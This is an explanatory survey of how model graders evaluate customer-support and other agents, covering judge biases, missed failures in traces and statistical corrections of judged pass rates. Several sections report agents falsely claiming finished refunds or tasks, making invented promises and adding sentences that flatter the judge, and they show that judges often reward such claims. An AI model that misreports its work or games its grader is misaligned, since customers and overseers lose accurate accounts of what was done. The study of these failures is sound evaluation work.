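Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test that separates a judge's preference for its own answers from its general tendency to choose worse ones. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a reference answer, and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the reference, and repeated the measurement. They count only the difference between the two probabilities as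 self-preference.

A model grader can seem to prefer its own answers when it is only bad at telling which answer is right. This was true of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of maths problems. It gave its own wrong answers a 32.9% chance of winning, but gave other models' wrong answers 4.7 points more. Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 54.1% chance, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, though on only 20 problems. Over 37,448 comparisons, the judges' general uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

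This test doesn't establish that self-preference is nearly gone, because the models are mostly old and the larger ones tended to keep more of the bias. The method also depends on the substitute being equally bad, which is easy to check for a sum but hard for an essay.

Awuni and colleagues looked for a bias towards the judge's whole model family. Judges from Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi compared answers from all four families, but never their own. The obvious measure is how much more support a judge gives its own family than the others. The results for Qwen and Yi show why this is misleading:

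| Average support | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| From the family's own judge, for its family | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| From the same judge, for the other families | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| From the other three judges, for this family | 54.4% | 42.1% |

Comparing the first row with the third keeps the answers the same and changes only the judge. By this measure, Qwen and Yi each have a bias of 7.6 points, Gemma has 8.4 and Llama has 3.4. The more obvious measure gives Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none, but it is also affected by answer quality. Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, so judges from every family gave Qwen more support.

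Familiar wording may be one reason judges favor answers from their own model family. Each word fragment was about twice as predictable to the judges in their own family's answers as in other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, since good writing may also be more predictable.

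Yang and colleagues tested 20 models as judges and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. They compared only answers that two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored as equally good. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for its own answers (+0.31), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers (−0.23).

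"Equally good" here means that GPT-5 and Gemini judged the answers equally good. If most other judges would have ranked Claude's answers lower, then Claude's ranking matched theirs and wasn't biased against its own work. Ansari's comparison avoids this problem, and there the newer Claude Sonnet 5 favoured its own answers by 0.65 places. The two results also come from different models and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. The shop can't infer the direction of a judge's bias from which company made the judge.

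Self-preference matters most when the shop considers moving its agent to another company's model. If the current agent runs on Claude, the candidate runs on GPT and the judge is Claude, the current agent may have an advantage. If the shop only rewrites the prompt and keeps the model, any such advantage mostly cancels out.

### Confident tone and text addressed to the judge

A model grader that can't check an agent's claims may reward a false reply because it sounds better. Without access to the payment record, it may prefer "Your refund is complete and will arrive by Friday" to "I have requested your refund but can't see it in the payment system yet", even when no refund exists. A rubric that asks whether the reply was clear and helpful makes this more likely.

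Confidence is sometimes relevant, because a customer whose refund has gone through deserves a definite answer. To test for the bias, the shop can take runs in which the refund failed, write a hesitant and a confident version of the same false claim, and check whether the grader, which should fail both, passes the confident one more often.

A reply can also contain text that is more likely to impress the judge than help the customer, such as "I have followed every step of the returns policy". This can happen without any intent to deceive, because engineers who try many prompts and keep the one with the highest score may select a prompt that produces such sentences. The shop can test for this by adding one such sentence to each of a set of failed conversations and counting how many then pass. It can also tell the judge to check the agent's claims about its own work and to quote the tool result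 that supports a pass. The text may still influence the judge, so the shop should repeat the test after adding these instructions.

### Measured effects of the remedies

The most common remedy for position bias is to ask twice with the answers swapped and record a tie if the verdicts differ. Another general remedy is to make the judge reason step by step before its verdict. Soumik tested both on MT-Bench and on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks appealing. The table gives the change in agreement with the human labels, in percentage points:

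| Judge | Swapping, MT-Bench | Swapping, LLMBar | Reasoning, MT-Bench | Reasoning, LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | −4.0 | +7.2 | +13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | −1.5 | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | −7.5 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | −11.1 | +0.4 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | −6.5 | +1.0 | +4.0 |

Many of the smaller changes could be chance, but swapping lowered every judge's score on LLMBar because it adds ties. One answer in each LLMBar pair is always better, so every tie is an error, and some ties replace a correct first verdict. An extra tie is often correct on MT-Bench, where people called about a quarter of the pairs a tie.

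Swapping the order of the answers works better for comparing two versions of an agent than for settling a single case. Suppose that over 100 tasks the new version wins 30 in both orders, the old version wins 20 in both orders, and the verdict changes with the order in the other 50. Counting those 50 as half a win for each version gives the new one 55 points and the old one 45. A fixed preference for the first position cancels out, but half the tasks don't help tell the versions apart, and grading costs twice as much.

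Swapping the order of the answers leaves other biases in place and can make them look smaller. Awuni and colleagues found an average family bias of 6.7 points when they counted changed verdicts as ties, but 21.1 points among pairs where the verdict stayed the same. Some judges contributed far more of those pairs than others, so the second figure is not a corrected estimate.

Reasoning before judging never lowered agreement in Soumik's tests, and it reduced the preference for formatting from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also shifted the preferences of GPT-4o and Claude towards longer answers. Its effect on self-preference is unpredictable. Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes raised this bias slightly, while Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced the bias in some judges and increased it in Qwen models. When a judge's reasoning leads back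 to its own earlier answer, it may only make the judge more confident in that answer.

Hiding the models' names is easy, but it removes less bias than one might expect. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names on 200 questions, average self-preference was 1.15 places, compared with 1.24 when the names were hidden. The judges evidently responded to something in the answers.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference with writing style removed. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated the sets from 1 to 7 without seeing which model had chosen them. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

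They then labelled sets of similar quality either as the judge's own selection or as another language model's. Sets labelled as the judge's own received an average rating of about 4.9, compared with 4.5 for those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges gave higher ratings to sets labelled as their own. Ansari's labels named specific models, and a judge may not connect a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself. The shop should keep phrases such as "your previous answer" out of its judge's prompt, but hiding names alone will not make the judge neutral.

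Using a judge from another family removes the advantage of familiar text, but the new judge has its own biases. If the shop is comparing agents built on Claude and GPT, a judge from either family is biased toward one of them, so a judge from a third family is safer. In Awuni's study, a panel with one judge from the same family as a candidate reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

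Switching to a judge from another model family can also do harm if the new judge is less accurate. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.875 between Claude Opus 4.6's judgments and the correct answers, compared with 0.606 for GPT-5.4 and 0.271 for Mixtral 8x22B. Removing a few points of family bias would not justify switching to a much weaker judge.

Asking judges about one quality at a time may reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five verdicts. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, but most of that came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three averaged a reduction of less than 20%. The judges were still about as good at recognising clearly better answers.

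Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same style before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. The shop can strip bullet points and bold type from copies of the replies before a judge checks them for accuracy. A judge of readability has to be given the replies as the customer saw them, so the shop has to compare that judge's preferences with people's instead.

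## Failures that model graders miss in agent runs

A judge can agree with people almost all the time and still miss most failures. Suppose 20 of the shop's 1,000 conversations failed, and the shop is comparing two judges. The first judge finds four of the failures and raises no false alarms, so it agrees with careful human labels on 98.4% of conversations. The second finds 18 but also flags 29 good conversations, so it agrees on 96.9%. If the shop chose by agreement, it would pick the first judge, which misses 16 of the 20 failures.

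Agreement with human preferences, such as the 80% on MT-Bench, is even less informative here, because in that test the judge picks the better of two answers without having to determine whether either is a failure. The shop needs to know the judge's recall (also called sensitivity). To measure it, someone has to look for failures among the conversations the judge passed.

Model graders also raise many false alarms when failures are rare. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs in which agents used websites and mark side effects, such as buying a product the user didn't want. In its most sensitive configuration, GPT-4o mini flagged 76% of the runs with side effects, but only 7% of its flags were right. Both figures can hold only if fewer than one run in ten had a side effect.

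### An ordering agent in production

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) measured recall for an agent that takes food and drink orders in South-East Asia. The agent searches a menu, changes the customer's cart and should place an order only after the customer confirms it. It was in production for a Singapore coffee brand, but a program generated the test conversations, most of which had five to nine customer messages.

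A model judge gave each conversation a pass or fail for brand voice, personalisation and understanding the customer's intent, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed overall. To find the real defects, an analyst read every message and tool call, and recorded a problem as a pattern only if it recurred. In the largest batch, a further check tried to refute each of the 147 findings and did not refute 85 of them.

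The gate caught two of nine patterns in one batch, or 22%, though with so few patterns the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of 23 defects. Problems that showed in a single message were more likely to be caught than those that only a comparison of several messages would reveal:

| Defect | Evidence needed | Rated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
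| Invented statistic, or reply in the wrong language | One message | Medium |
| Item in the cart that the customer never ordered | Several messages | Low |
| Order placed without confirmation, or confirmation ignored | Several messages | Very low |
| "Confirm my order" no longer tied to the right order after other questions | Whole conversation | Almost none |

The gate did so badly mainly because it didn't use the judge's verdicts. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule, so even a perfect judge could not have improved the gate's result of zero out of 23.

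The judge's records from 220 conversations contain 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which describe a problem with the cart or the confirmation step. The rubric had no category for such problems, so the judge marked down brand voice in 113 of those cases. Half of the 30 patterns that people confirmed were in areas the rubric did not cover, such as cart contents and allergies.

Zhang and colleagues may be too generous in concluding that the judge often noticed the defects. When two people separately labelled a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 19% and the other in 11%, while the judge wrote bug notes on 57% of its 220. Unless the two sets of conversations were very different, many of those notes must have been false alarms. The study shows that the company's checks failed as a whole, but it gives no clear figure for the judge's own recall. The human annotators missed defects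 too, since they found 16 defective conversations between them but agreed on only eight.

The exact rates probably don't apply to ordinary traffic, because the program generated many difficult requests and only one analyst identified the 23 defects. But any company could make the mistake of leaving a gate disconnected. The shop can check for it by running a conversation with a known false refund through its whole system and seeing whether anyone gets an alert.

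### Faults planted in correct runs

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) avoids human labelling by planting faults in runs known to be correct. At a simulated support desk much like the shop's, a script verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, issues a refund or escalates the case, and replies. A program then changes one step and replays the run, so every faulty run has a correct counterpart.

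Four of the six fault types leave the reply unchanged: using the wrong tool, looking up an invented product code, refunding without an eligibility check and refunding the wrong amount. The other two are stopping early and adding an invented promise to the reply. Qwen 2.5 14B, a small model, graded all 400 runs twice, first using only the customer's request and the final reply, then using the full trace with instructions to check each step.

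| Runs | Number | Flagged from the reply | Flagged when checking each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault leaves the reply unchanged | 200 | 55% | 100% |
| Agent stops early | 50 | 100% | 96% |
| Reply contains an invented promise | 50 | 50% | 18% |
| Correct | 100 | 33% | 0% |

When the judge saw only the reply, it could not tell the four fault types in the first row from their correct twins, because its input was identical for both. It flagged between 34% and 76% of each fault type, but it flagged the twins just as often, including 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, so its apparent recall was only its false-alarm rate on those kinds of request.

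Youden's J would not have revealed this. The judge flagged 55% of the runs with these faults and 33% of all correct runs, which gives a J of 0.22 even though it did not detect the faults. The gap arose because the program had planted more of these faults in refund cases, which the judge tended to flag whether or not they contained a fault. Mohammadi therefore uses paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their correct twins flagged, which is zero for these faults.

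When checking each step, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. With only 100 correct runs tested, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of the shop's conversations failed, about 40% of its flags would be wrong.

The judge's performance depended on its instructions as well as its access to the trace. In a later run, it saw every step but was told to report only faults that the reply gave it a reason to suspect. Its paired discrimination on the four fault types was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it was told to check each step. It still caught every refund that was for the wrong amount or skipped the eligibility check, but it caught only six of the 50 cases in which the agent used the wrong tool.

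The judge also missed most of the invented promises in the agent's replies, even though it checked the agent's steps. It caught only nine of the 50, and eight of those nine used the same wording. In one run it missed, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, but the trace showed no subscription. The judge went through all six steps and reported that the agent had followed the procedure. The shop may need a separate judge to compare each claim in the reply with the trace, though Mohammadi did not test one.

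A judge can also achieve high recall by flagging almost every run. Llama 3.1 8B, with the instructions to check each step, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. It had a recall of 99% and an F1 score of 0.85, but it flagged every correct run.

The testbed can't show how well these judges would catch an agent's own mistakes. Each planted run contains one fault in an otherwise perfect procedure. The wrong-amount refunds were also unusually easy to catch, because the reply still stated the correct amount, which contradicted the payment record.

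When Qwen ran the desk itself for 60 conversations, a rule-based checker found 13 failures, all of them early stops. The step-checking judge caught six of these and flagged four of the other 47 conversations, for a J of 0.38. The reply-only judge caught 11 and flagged 18, for a J of 0.46. With so few failures, neither judge has a clear advantage. In the same series of tests, the step-checking judge had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the seven real early stops it missed, the agent looked up the order and then gave an answer that sounded final.

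### Confident endings and long traces

Advani measured how often agents falsely claim to have finished a task and whether model judges catch those claims. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded runs from tau2-bench. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a higher failure score to a randomly chosen false claim than to a randomly chosen success. The best judge reached 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Giving judges the full task specification did not help.

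The judges treated a confident ending as evidence of success. Advani paired runs in which the agent falsely claimed success with runs in which it admitted failure, and the judges gave the admitted failure the higher failure score in 70–82% of pairs. If the shop's judge does the same, an agent that hides its failures will usually score better than one that admits them.

A simple classifier based on word counts did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false claims and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because false claims were much more common in its test runs. The published precision and recall imply that about 45% of the judge's runs contained false claims, compared with 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs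 could have found only about 22% of the false claims.

AUROC is the better comparison because it doesn't depend on how common failures are, and the classifier still scores higher on it. But the classifier's score fell to about 0.7 when it was moved between airline and retail conversations, so the shop would have to train one on its own labels. Newer judges may also do better than the five in this test.

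The length of a trace can mislead a judge too. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines trajectory-length bias as a preference for the longer of two traces even when the extra steps add nothing. To test for it, the shop can add repeated order lookups to copies of good runs and count how often the judge prefers the padded copy. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found a related "effort bias", in which judges rewarded unnecessary tool calls over a direct answer. When Advani showed judges only an agent's list of tool calls, they also took longer lists as a sign of success.

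Judges can also be too strict with long runs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges on the web-agent runs from AgentRewardBench. The judges recognised 84–88% of successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18–48% among the longest. Long runs may involve harder tasks, so length may not be the cause. *Aligning Agents via Planning* also found that judges' accuracy dropped sharply on traces above 32,000 tokens, where several did worse than chance. The drop was steepest when a judge had to compare two full traces in one prompt.

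A judge that misses more successes in longer runs can distort a comparison between two agents. Suppose the old and new versions of the shop's agent both succeed in 80% of conversations, and the judge wrongly passes 10% of each version's failures. The new version double-checks its work, so its runs are longer, and the judge passes only 65% of its successes, compared with 85% for the old version. The measured success rates would be 70% for the old version and 54% for the new one, even though the two succeed equally often. The shop should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for short and long runs.

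### Meta's judges and reviewers

Luo and Gao report that the J of the model judges Meta uses to detect agent faults rose over four audits, from −0.022 to 0.22, 0.33 and finally 0.550. The judges had been in use for over a year before the first audit, and the people who reviewed their verdicts had been making up for their errors.

For one agent, a continuous audit showed gains over four and a half months, then almost no change for about ten weeks. During those ten weeks, the judges' J for missing business data fell by 0.07, about two-fifths of its earlier gain. Meta changed its guidelines, judges and reviewer training throughout, so the audits can't show which change helped.

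Luo and Gao also compared model judges, people and a combined process on two agents. Task completion is the positive class, so precision is the share of "completed" verdicts that were right. The values of J are approximate and are calculated from the other three columns.

| | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, judge | 66.7% | 53.8% | 75.6% | 0.40 |
| Agent A, people | 51.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% | 0.38 |
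| Agent A, both | 71.4% | 76.9% | 82.1% | 0.62 |
| Agent B, judge | 55.8% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 0.46 |
| Agent B, people | 56.1% | 51.4% | 75.0% | 0.36 |
| Agent B, both | 67.6% | 71.4% | 81.7% | 0.57 |

On Agent A, the judge failed to recognize many completed tasks, while people accepted many failed ones. Because they made different mistakes, a disagreement often pointed to a correctable error. But a more senior reviewer settles disagreements in Meta's review process, so some of the improvement may come from that reviewer's skill.

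The study is observational and gives no confidence intervals. The percentages for Agent A are consistent with a sample of just 78 conversations. With a sample that small, the combined process would have graded only five more conversations correctly than the judge alone. The advantage appears for both agents, so it is less likely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

### Benchmarks of judges

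None of the 12 model judges reached 70% precision on the web-agent runs that Lù and colleagues collected, meaning that more than 30% of the runs each judge passed had failed. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had higher precision, at 84%, but recognised only 56% of the successful runs. The model judges are old, and newer benchmarks also examine individual steps.

In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or wrong. Two annotators agreed on 89% of steps. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the final labels on only 67–72%, even though annotators could consult those models' answers while labelling. In a wider test of 20 models, judges were too generous and often confused harmless exploration with errors. Judging steps can add information that the outcome lacks, since 8% of steps were wrong even in successful tau2-bench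 runs.

A judge may also flag the right step for the wrong reason. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had people check the errors that judges reported in customer-service and coding runs. About 88% of the best judge's flags pointed to a real error, but only about 65% also had a correct explanation. People reviewed only runs in which a judge had flagged something, so these figures don't measure how many errors the judges missed.

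More recent judges are close to people on some questions and far behind on others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge of long computer tasks. Its F1 score was 94.3 on whether a step completed part of the task, compared with 97.6 for a second human annotator, but 61.9 against 91.6 on whether that part was possible. The model labelled far fewer parts impossible than people did, and extra reasoning made this worse. A judge with this weakness might mark down the shop's agent for not doing something no agent could have done.

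*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more accurate judges also rank agents better, using 931 human-labelled runs by agents that operate phones. The study combined six judging methods with five models, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. A simple method that showed the model up to 48 screenshots did about as well as more elaborate methods, or better. With GPT-5-mini, it used 3,500 tokens per run, compared with 21,900 for one of the elaborate methods.

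Judges with higher accuracy ranked the agents more as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between accuracy and agreement with the human ranking. The correlation was 0.87 for balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and always puts judges in the same order as J. Precision had a correlation of zero, probably because a judge can achieve high precision by passing only the most obvious successes. Some of the link between accuracy and ranking is automatic, since the researchers measured both on the same runs.

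Wang, Gu and colleagues also used judges to train a phone agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that earn a reward. They trained it with rewards from a rule-based checker or from one of three model judges:

| Source of the reward | Accuracy of the source | Best success rate of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% |
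| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% |

The order suggests that better judges produce better agents, but the evidence comes from only one judging method and one set of tasks. The rule-based checker also graded the trained agents, which gave an advantage to the agent that had learned from it. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 marked fewer failed runs as successes. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better, which might mean that rewarding failures does more harm than overlooking successes. This is uncertain because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

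## Correcting a model grader's scores with human labels

A team can estimate an agent's success rate with an imperfect model grader if it knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. Doctors have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies that correction to model graders.

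### From the judged pass rate to the true one

The positive class is now success, not failure as in the table at the start. For the shop's judge, sensitivity (q1, the share of good conversations it passes) is therefore 0.95, and specificity (q0, the share of failed conversations it flags) is 0.60. J is still 0.55.

Let θ be the true success rate. The judge passes a share q1 of the successes and, by mistake, a share 1 − q0 of the failures. The pass rate it reports is therefore, on average,

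p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0) = J × θ + (1 − q0).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / J.

If 90% of the shop's conversations succeed, the judge passes 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.40 = 0.895, or 89.5% of them. The correction converts this back to (0.895 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55 = 0.90, or 90%.

The raw score is only half a point too low here, but that is a coincidence. In 1,000 conversations, the judge wrongly fails 45 good ones and wrongly passes 40 bad ones, so its mistakes almost cancel. At other success rates they don't:

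| True success rate | Judged pass rate | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73.0% | +13.0 |
| 80% | 84.0% | +4.0 |
| 90% | 89.5% | −0.5 |
| 98% | 93.9% | −4.1 |

The judge would pass 40% of the conversations of an agent that failed every customer, and 95% of those of a perfect agent. This compresses all real differences into a range of 55 points, so a rise in true failures from 10% to 20% appears as a rise from 10.5% to 16%. Dividing the measured change by J recovers the true change. An experiment on live users still needs more users, because the measured difference is smaller.

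The correction needs both error rates, and overall agreement can't replace them. The shop's judge grades 91.5% of conversations correctly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge with that level of agreement could overstate or understate the success rate by up to 8.5 points, depending on which kind of mistake it makes. Such a judge is certain to rank two agents correctly only if their success rates differ by more than 17 points.

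Significance tests on a model grader's raw scores can produce too many false positives even when the grader agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between equally good systems. With a pass/fail judge whose kappa with people was 0.81, tests on the raw scores found a difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

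### The margin of error

The shop has to estimate q1 and q0 from a calibration set, so the corrected score is less certain than the raw one. With n judged conversations, m0 labelled failures and m1 labelled successes, its variance is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J².

Suppose the shop has 1,000 judged conversations and, separately, 100 human labels of each class. The standard error is 4.1 points, and the 95% interval extends about 8 points either side of 90%. The usual interval for the raw score would extend only 1.9 points either side, because it ignores uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. Lee and colleagues also adjust the formula for small samples, which changes these figures slightly. In their simulations, the adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the raw score's interval almost never did, except at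 a few success rates.

Judging more conversations would barely reduce the margin, which would be 7.2 points even with an unlimited number. About three quarters of the variance comes from the 100 labelled successes, because most conversations are successes and an error in q1 affects all of them. If the true q1 is one point lower than the estimate, the corrected score is too low by 0.90 / 0.55 = 1.6 points. A one-point error in q0 changes the score by only 0.2 points.

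The shop should therefore label more successes than failures, even though the judge is much worse at recognising failures. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for dividing the labels:

m0 / m1 = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q0) / (1 − q1)).

For the shop this is 0.117 × √8, or about one third. With 50 failures and 150 successes, the margin falls from 8.0 to 7.1 points at no extra cost. The rule assumes a more accurate judge than this one, but the exact optimum, 40 and 160, gives almost the same margin. Since nobody knows q1 and q0 beforehand, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each class and using the estimates from those to divide the rest.

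In practice, it is hard to find failures without distorting q0. If the shop collects its labelled failures from conversations the judge flagged, the judge will appear to catch all of them. Complaints are a safer source, but the failures customers notice may also be the easiest for a judge to detect. A random sample avoids both problems. Of 200 random conversations, about 20 would be failures, and the margin would be 7.4 points, which is hardly worse than with the best division.

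If people label 200 random conversations and the shop reports the share that succeeded, the margin of error is 4.2 points, so for a single measurement the shop would do better to ignore its judge than to correct it this way. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone. At a 90% success rate, a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures needs to be right about 93% of the time on each. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

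The correction is more useful when the shop measures the same agent every week. The shop can reuse the grader's estimated error rates for as long as they hold, whereas reporting human labels alone requires new labels each week. An error in the estimated rates also affects any two weeks alike, so most of it cancels when the shop compares them. With 10,000 judged conversations a week and no real change, the margin of error on the weekly difference would be about 1.5 points, compared with 5.9 points using a new sample of 200 human labels each week.

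### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative, prediction-powered inference (PPI), corrects the judge's pass rate without estimating the judge's error rates. People label a random sample of the conversations being measured, and the shop subtracts the human pass rate on that sample from the judge's. It then subtracts this gap from the judge's pass rate on the other conversations. If people pass 180 of 200 sampled conversations and the judge passes 179, the gap is −0.5 percentage points, so a judged pass rate of 89.5% on the other conversations becomes 90%.

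A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the rest − judge's pass rate on the sample).

The term in brackets compares the judge's pass rates on the unlabelled and labelled conversations. If the judge passes more of the unlabelled ones, the labelled sample was probably worse than usual, and the human pass rate should go up a little. A λ of 0 ignores the judge, and a λ of 1 gives plain PPI. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human labels, and is about 0.44 for the shop.

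With 1,000 judged conversations and another 200 that people label, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, 100 failures and 100 successes | 8.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, 50 failures and 150 successes | 7.1 |
| Plain PPI, random labels | 4.5 |
| Human labels alone, random | 4.2 |
| PPI++, random labels | 3.6 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI never has higher variance than Rogan-Gladen when samples are large. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using about 40 to 50 human labels and judges with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide on average, which makes them almost uninformative on a scale from 0 to 100. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide.

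Plain PPI does worse than human labels alone in the shop's case because it trusts a mediocre judge completely. Dorner and colleagues show that PPI++ with the best λ never does worse. The number of human labels it is worth is

labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all conversations)),

where ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For the shop, ρ² is 0.29, so 200 labels are worth 264. The judge has saved people from reading 64 conversations. In Arawjo's simulations the effort became worthwhile at a ρ² of about 0.4, where the labels were worth 1.57 times as many on average. Below 0.2, Arawjo recommends discarding the judge's scores and analysing only the human labels.

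Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A company that grades its newest agent with a model of similar ability is therefore unlikely to cut its labelling costs by much more than half.

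The two methods fail under different conditions. PPI assumes that the labelled conversations are a random sample of the ones being measured. If the shop used a golden set with 100 successes and 100 failures, the judge would pass 135 of the 200 and people would pass 100, a gap of 17.5 points. Subtracting that gap from the judge's 89.5% pass rate gives 72%, which is far too low. Rogan-Gladen would still return 90%, because it needs only the judge's error rates to be the same in the golden set and in live traffic. It also keeps working if the agent gets worse. If the judge's error rates change, Rogan-Gladen becomes unreliable, but PPI with fresh random labels still works.

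Both methods treat the human labels as correct. If reviewers believe the agent whenever it says it has issued a refund, the corrected score will accurately estimate how often reviewers are satisfied, even if some of those refunds were never issued.

### One calibration set for two agents

Since Rogan-Gladen describes the judge, it is tempting to measure q1 and q0 once and use them for every agent. This halves the labelling when a company compares two. It also reduces the correction to a single step, because the constant terms cancel:

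corrected difference = raw difference / J.

As long as J is positive, the correction does not change which agent scores higher. If the judge ranks the wrong agent first, the correction widens that agent's lead.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives the estimates of Gemma's lead, in points, with 95% intervals:

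| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The shared correction divided the raw difference of −12.7 points by 0.38, which gives about −33. This more than doubled the error, from 17.5 points to 37.8, and the interval excluded the true difference by a wide margin. Using separate labels for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ gave the right winner but overstated the lead by about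 ten points.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values with its interval. This would have given a clear warning in the biology case, but it would have missed the error on maths questions. There the two models were practically equal, at +0.3 points, and the interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

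Reusing a grader's error rates can fail even between two versions of the same agent, which are more alike than Gemma and Qwen. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) tested 20 pairs of successive configurations of a coding agent on 250 real software issues, where running the project's tests shows whether a patch works. Correcting the new version's score with the grader's error rates on the old version raised the error in the comparison between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The size of the increase is uncertain because nearly a quarter of the resampled ratios between the two errors were undefined.

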